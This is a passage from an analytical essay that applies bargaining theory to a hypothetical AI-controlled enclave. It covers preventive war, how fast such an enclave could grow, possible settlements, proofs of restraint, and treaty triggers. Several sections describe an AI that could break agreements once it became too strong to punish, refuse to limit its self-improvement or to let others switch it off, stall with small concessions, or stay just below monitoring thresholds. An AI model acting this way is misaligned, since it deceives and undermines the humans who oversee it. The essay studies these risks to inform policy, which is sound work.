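Suppose the coalition and the enclave have 100 units of resources to divide this year and another 100 next year. A war destroys a tenth of whatever remains, and the winner takes the rest. The coalition has an 80 percent chance of winning this year but only a 30 percent chance next year, because the enclave is growing.

If the coalition fights now, it can expect 80 percent of 180, or 144, which leaves the enclave with 36. The enclave offers the coalition all 100 units this year and 50 next year. That would give the coalition 150 and the enclave 50, more than either expects from war. But by next year the enclave could expect 63 from fighting (70 percent of 90), and it would no longer settle for 50. The coalition can therefore count on only 37 next year, for a total of 137. That is less than 144, so the coalition attacks now, even though both sides preferred the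 deal.

The deal would have held if power had shifted more slowly. If the coalition still expected even odds in a war next year, the enclave could get only 45 by fighting then. The coalition could count on 55 next year and 155 in total, so it would have no reason to attack.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the rising side's power grows by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. In symbols, the coalition attacks if

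δM_E(t+1) − M_E(t) > B − [M_E(t) + M_C(t)]

B is the value of everything the two sides have to divide from time t on. M_E(t) and M_C(t) are what the enclave and the coalition could each expect from fighting at time t. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value of something received next period compared with the same thing now. In the example, next year's resources are worth as much as this year's, so δ is 1. The enclave's expected gain from fighting rises by 27, from 36 to 63, while peace saves only 20. If the odds next year were even, the increase would be 9, and the deal would hold.

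For a long dispute in which both sides care a lot about the future, Powell gives a simpler version, Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and d is the share of resources that a war destroys. If a war would destroy 20 percent, the coalition should attack when it expects the enclave's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If a war would destroy half, no increase is large enough. By this logic, governments would more readily tolerate an enclave that could do terrible damage than one they could still remove with little destruction.

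The model assumes that winning a war will still involve heavy losses. In later years, the coalition can be sure of keeping only what the enclave could not gain by fighting. If the enclave became strong enough to win easily and with few losses, the coalition could be sure of keeping almost nothing. An AI that powerful would have no more need to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. For this reason, Goldstein limits his argument to AIs roughly as powerful as humans. He considers this a wide middle range of AI abilities, but one reader of his introduction to the paper disagreed.

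An enclave could intend never to attack anyone and still face a preventive strike. Fearon stresses that the declining side may strike because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push Austria-Hungary around in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise not to. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to risk war.

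### How long could a coalition wait?

Suppose stopping the enclave is worth 100 to the coalition. Acting today would mean losses of 10, and those losses double every six months as the AI builds more factories and better defences. They would be 20 after six months, 40 after a year and 80 after 18 months. They would pass 100 just before 20 months, and from then on the coalition would lose more by acting than it would gain.

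A state acting alone would lose its reason to attack sooner than a group would. If the only state able to attack by itself would receive 40 of the 100, it should stop being willing to attack after a year. For the next eight months, only a group sharing the burden would have reason to act, and groups usually act more slowly.

The table shows how long governments took to begin the main military action in five earlier crises, and what the coalition in the example would have to pay if it waited as long.

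| Crisis | Approximate delay | Cost if it doubles every 6 months | Cost if it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2011 | 1 month | 11 | 11 |
| Kuwait, 1990–91 | 5.5 months | 19 | 14 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 13 months | 45 | 21 |
| Katanga, 1960–62 | 30 months | 320 | 57 |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 41 months | 1,140 | 107 |

If the enclave became twice as hard to defeat every six months, the coalition would be in time after a delay as long as those over Libya, Kuwait or Kosovo, but far too late after one as long as those over Katanga or Bosnia. The quick cases also had obvious triggers. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and Libyan forces were advancing on Benghazi, a large rebel-held city. A quiet enclave might be more like Iran's nuclear programme. An opposition group exposed two secret Iranian sites in August 2002, but the Security Council didn't impose sanctions until December 2006.

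A coalition would also need time to finish the war. The campaign against Islamic State began quickly but took more than four years. Powell cites figures showing that wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average. A coalition that began a war of that length after six months would still be fighting when the 20 months ended.

These comparisons may be too pessimistic. Delay in the earlier crises harmed people, especially Bosnians, but the outside governments didn't expect their own losses from waiting to double every six months. Governments that expected this from an AI-controlled enclave might act sooner.

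### How fast an enclave might grow

The six-month doubling time is an assumption, and current estimates for an automated economy are slower. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work, using 2017 production methods and no new inventions. It is based on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Physical output would double roughly every year if the economy reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, also estimates that the number of robots would double in about a year at first.

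If the cost of stopping the enclave doubled every 12 months, the coalition would have about 40 months to act instead of 20. If it doubled every 20 months, the coalition would have about five and a half years, long enough for any of the delays in the table, including the one over Bosnia.

Growth could also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled, and that doublings might eventually take days or weeks. If the first doubling took 12 months, the second six and the third three, the coalition would have about 21 months instead of 40. If the growth rate doubled only after every third doubling, the coalition would still have about 38 months.

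A new enclave would probably start slowly. Binder notes that today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools needed to make them, so he expects total production to take several years to double even after AI can do all human cognitive work. If machines couldn't do one task in 20, he argues, people whose other work had disappeared could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That works for a country with millions of spare workers, but an enclave with few residents would have to hire people from outside or persuade them to move there.

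Binder's tables describe a national economy with every industry it needs, but an enclave that imported its chips could expand only as fast as its suppliers allowed. Such calculations show that very fast growth is possible but give little indication of how likely it is, as a comment posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), fairly points out.

The coalition could automate its own economies too, starting from a much larger base. If its output doubled every 20 months while the enclave's doubled every 12, the enclave would double in size relative to the coalition only every 30 months. If the cost of an attack depended only on relative size, the coalition would have more than eight years to act. But some of the cost depends on the enclave's absolute capabilities. For example, a missile that can destroy a city remains just as threatening when the coalition's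 economy grows.

The coalition can gain by waiting if it learns whether the enclave is hostile. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that it is, and stopping it brings a benefit of 100 if it is hostile and nothing if it isn't. Acting today would bring losses of 10, and these double every six months. The average net benefit of acting today is then 20. If six months of inspections would settle the question, the coalition could act only against a hostile enclave, with losses of 20. That gives a net benefit of 80 with a probability of 30 percent, or 24 on average, so the coalition should wait for the inspections. If they took a year, the average would be only 18, and the coalition should act at once. Real inspections would rarely give such a clear answer, which makes waiting less attractive than in this example.

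### The case for a settlement

Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own as one of several ways to prevent a war. He would give AIs property and contract rights so that both sides gained more from peace. He would also let them become citizens of existing countries or set up a democratic AI state, since democracies have rarely fought each other. Finally, he would limit how fast AI systems improve.

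A recognised border would help both sides avoid escalation by clarifying which moves counted as an attack, but it wouldn't limit what the AI built behind it. Trade would give both sides more to lose from a war, which makes a deal easier in Powell's model. Trade helps less as the enclave becomes self-sufficient, because the AI then has less to lose than its customers. The evidence on democracies comes from countries whose voters could die in a war and could disagree about starting one, so it may not apply to a million copies of the same AI, which might all vote the same way.

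Limiting an AI's ability to improve itself would be the most useful of these measures, because it would reduce the shift in power. But Goldstein also explains that an AI might refuse, because its abilities to improve itself and to prevent others from switching it off are both sources of power, and conceding either would weaken it in the next negotiation. Making AIs citizens of existing states might remove the motive for founding an enclave, but it would do less about an enclave that already had its own missiles.

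In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, makes a more optimistic case. He considers an AI that cares nothing for people and wants as many resources as it can get, and asks what it would do as people become less able to resist.

If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI trades with them. If they can't punish it but can move their production to a rival AI's territory, it takes less so that they will stay. If they have nowhere to go, a patient AI should tax them instead of robbing them, because people who lose everything stop producing. Suppose the AI can either seize 100 units now and 10 a year afterwards, or tax them 40 every year. It should choose the tax if it values next year's resources at least two-thirds as much as this year's.

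Thompson's bleakest case builds on the economist Peter Leeson's 2007 study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. In this case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything. People therefore produce just enough to live on and leave little worth stealing, which gives the AI a reason to pay them for goods they haven't made yet.

This is a good reason to doubt that a powerful AI would necessarily destroy everyone, but a weaker reason to make a deal with a growing enclave, because it assumes that people would go on producing something the AI couldn't get more easily without them. Thompson thinks they would, since the AI's computers would be more useful for other work than for mining zinc. But suppose robots on the seized land could produce 50 units a year. The AI would then get 100 units at first and 50 every year afterwards, so it would never prefer a tax of 40.

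Thompson's AI behaves best while people can still punish it. The commitment problem arises because an enclave could become too strong to punish and then break its earlier agreements. Patience wouldn't prevent this. A patient AI might prefer taxing people to robbing them, but it could also trade honestly for years while it waited to become that strong.

Governments might also reject some of the outcomes Thompson counts as better than catastrophe. He accepts that in one of them the AI would be a slave-owner with a reason to keep its slaves productive. A government could sensibly fight to avoid that, even if it was confident that its people would survive.

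### Could an enclave prove its restraint?

A rising power can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon points out that European states gaining territory sometimes let their rivals gain some as well, to remove the rivals' reason to attack. An enclave could similarly close its chip factory, send its newest machines abroad, or keep its servers above ground within reach of foreign missiles.

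*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem: how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises might not be enough, because a government with bad intentions could make the same promises, break them once it was dominant and accept the damage to its reputation. Fines or deposits that seem enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. And a government's intentions can change when its leaders are replaced or when power changes them. An enclave's intentions could change too, since the AI that signed an agreement might later replace itself with a system that had different goals.

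Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make breaking the promise very difficult or impossible. They conclude that restraint is hard to prove if everyone is certain that one side will become dominant, but easier if its rivals are unsure. A little reassurance might then be enough to stop them attacking. This is encouraging for relations between states, but it is also a warning about an enclave, because a hostile AI might need to offer very little to governments that already thought disaster unlikely.

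An AI that gave up its defences would have to trust the coalition in return, and it would surely know what happened to Libya and Ukraine. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and NATO bombing helped rebels overthrow its government in 2011. Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances that Russia later broke.

The most stable settlement might therefore let the enclave keep enough weapons to make an attack painful but prevent it from expanding its industry. In Powell's terms, war would be very destructive and the future shift in power would be small. The coalition would have to count the enclave's chips and factories regularly, and it could do little about software improvements or copies of the AI hidden elsewhere.

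### How hope of a settlement weakens the will to fight

A government that expects a settlement to work has less reason to join a coalition, even if that expectation is wrong. The distant state in the earlier example expects to lose 200 by doing nothing and 50 by acting. If it comes to believe that a settlement has an 80 percent chance of preventing the disaster, its expected loss from doing nothing falls to 40, and it should stay out.

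The AI wouldn't have to convince every government. In the earlier example of a blockade by 20 suppliers, each should join if it thought the others were 96 percent reliable, but not if it thought they were 95 percent reliable. A supplier that considered the settlement worthless might still drop out because it expected a more trusting supplier to do so.

Negotiations also take time. Suppose diplomats ask for six months to reach a settlement that would give the coalition everything it wants, which is worth 100, and the coalition will attack if they fail. An attack would achieve the same aims, but the coalition's losses would be 10 if it attacked now and 20 if it attacked after the talks. Attacking now is therefore worth 90. If the talks have an even chance of success, the coalition gets 100 half the time and 80 half the time, which also averages 90. It should agree to talks only if they have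 a better than even chance of producing a settlement that will hold.

The same test applies if the diplomats ask for another six months, as long as an attack would still be worthwhile afterwards. After two extensions, the losses from an attack would have risen from 10 to 80. Diplomacy makes more sense against a slower enclave: if the losses doubled only once a year, six months of talks would be worth trying with a 29 percent chance of success.

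An AI that wanted time could keep that estimate high by making small concessions, such as releasing a few prisoners, admitting inspectors to an old site or agreeing on rules for shipping. These could be real progress, and a sincere AI might offer them too, so the coalition would learn more by asking for something that slowed the enclave's growth, such as closing a chip factory.

Britain's policy before the Second World War shows how hope of a settlement can delay a war, and how that hope can end. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands in March 1939. Powell argues that Britain went to war that September because it had learned enough about Hitler to see that it would not accept his terms, not because it still misunderstood him. Historians disagree about whether Britain gained from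 the extra year. Britain built fighters and radar stations, but Germany also rearmed and took over Czech arms factories.

### Agreeing in advance what would trigger action

Suppose a coalition would normally need six months to agree about the threat, four to get legal authority and eight to recruit the suppliers it needs. It would act after 18 months, when the cost in the original example reaches 80. If governments had prepared well enough to do all this in six months, the cost would be 20.

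States could start by agreeing on a trigger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for treaties on advanced AI and found that most use computing power. Their rules apply once training a system takes more than a set number of operations, from 10^21 to 10^25 depending on the proposal. Computing power is relatively easy to detect and measure, and few companies make the chips. But better methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so any threshold goes out of date. One proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and two researchers in the review suggest every couple of months.

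A large amount of computing could oblige an enclave's owners or host to accept an inspection, even though it would not show that the enclave was hostile. A refusal could then trigger an embargo without further argument about the enclave's intentions. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal to make developers prove their systems are safe. They also report the researcher Luca Righetti's advice to identify the test results that would convince policymakers and the public, then design tests that could produce them. Governments could likewise decide in advance what evidence about an enclave would be enough.

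Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could inspect developers and order them to pause. This might stop a company from creating a dangerous AI, but an AI that already controlled its territory would ignore the order.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that goes further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited large training runs, tracked AI chips and checked how their owners used them. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack projects that broke the rules, even in countries that hadn't signed. The institute's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. The agreement also couldn't cancel a non-member's protection under the UN Charter, but members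 could use it to agree on who would decide whether to attack and what they would have to try first.

Goldstein suggests a narrower pledge by governments to intervene against an AI revolution in a weak state. The pledge might deter AIs from attempting one if they believed governments would keep it.

Leaders don't always follow through on their own triggers. President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line", but a year later he called off the vote on striking the country. A trigger for an embargo is easier to honour than one for bombing, because a mistaken embargo is easier to reverse. An AI might also stay just below any published threshold. Governments could counter this by using several signs at once, such as electricity use, chip purchases and refused inspections, and by keeping some of the exact thresholds secret.

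### Pledges and compensation funds

An embargo treaty modelled on the Montreal Protocol would take effect only once enough suppliers had signed, and too high a threshold could keep it from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has still not come into force because 44 named countries must all ratify it, including India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have never signed. An embargo treaty that named every country that makes advanced chips or machine tools could let one reluctant government block it in the same way. The treaty would be more practical if it took effect once its members could cut off the supply of a single essential part.

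Existing commitments can speed up a decision. NATO's members first invoked their mutual defence clause on 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, and American and British forces began bombing Afghanistan less than four weeks later. But a member had clearly been attacked, and the United States could do most of the fighting itself. An alliance would decide more slowly about an enclave that had attacked nobody.

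Governments could also set aside money for states that an embargo would hurt. The Montreal Protocol has had a fund since 1990 that helps developing countries pay for substitute chemicals. An embargo fund should already contain money when the crisis begins, because a trading partner that has just lost its main supplier can't wait for foreign parliaments to vote on aid. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations used a share of Iraq's oil income to pay about $52 billion in claims for losses from the invasion of Kuwait, but it didn't make the last payment until January 2022. A coalition might eventually refill its fund with assets seized from the enclave, but it couldn't rely on them to get the embargo started.

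### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China would matter more than any other pair of governments. American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement was a useful precedent, but it concerned each government's control over its own forces. The two governments didn't settle who would call whom about an AI that neither controlled, or what evidence they would share.

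A telephone line wouldn't be enough by itself. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China declined the call. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had good reason to want a back channel in place before a crisis.

The two governments could agree on some practical matters without much trust. They could decide which officials must answer, what technical records each would send within the first day, and how each would warn the other before disabling a data centre. They could then rehearse the procedure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and its operators have exchanged test messages every hour to check that it works.
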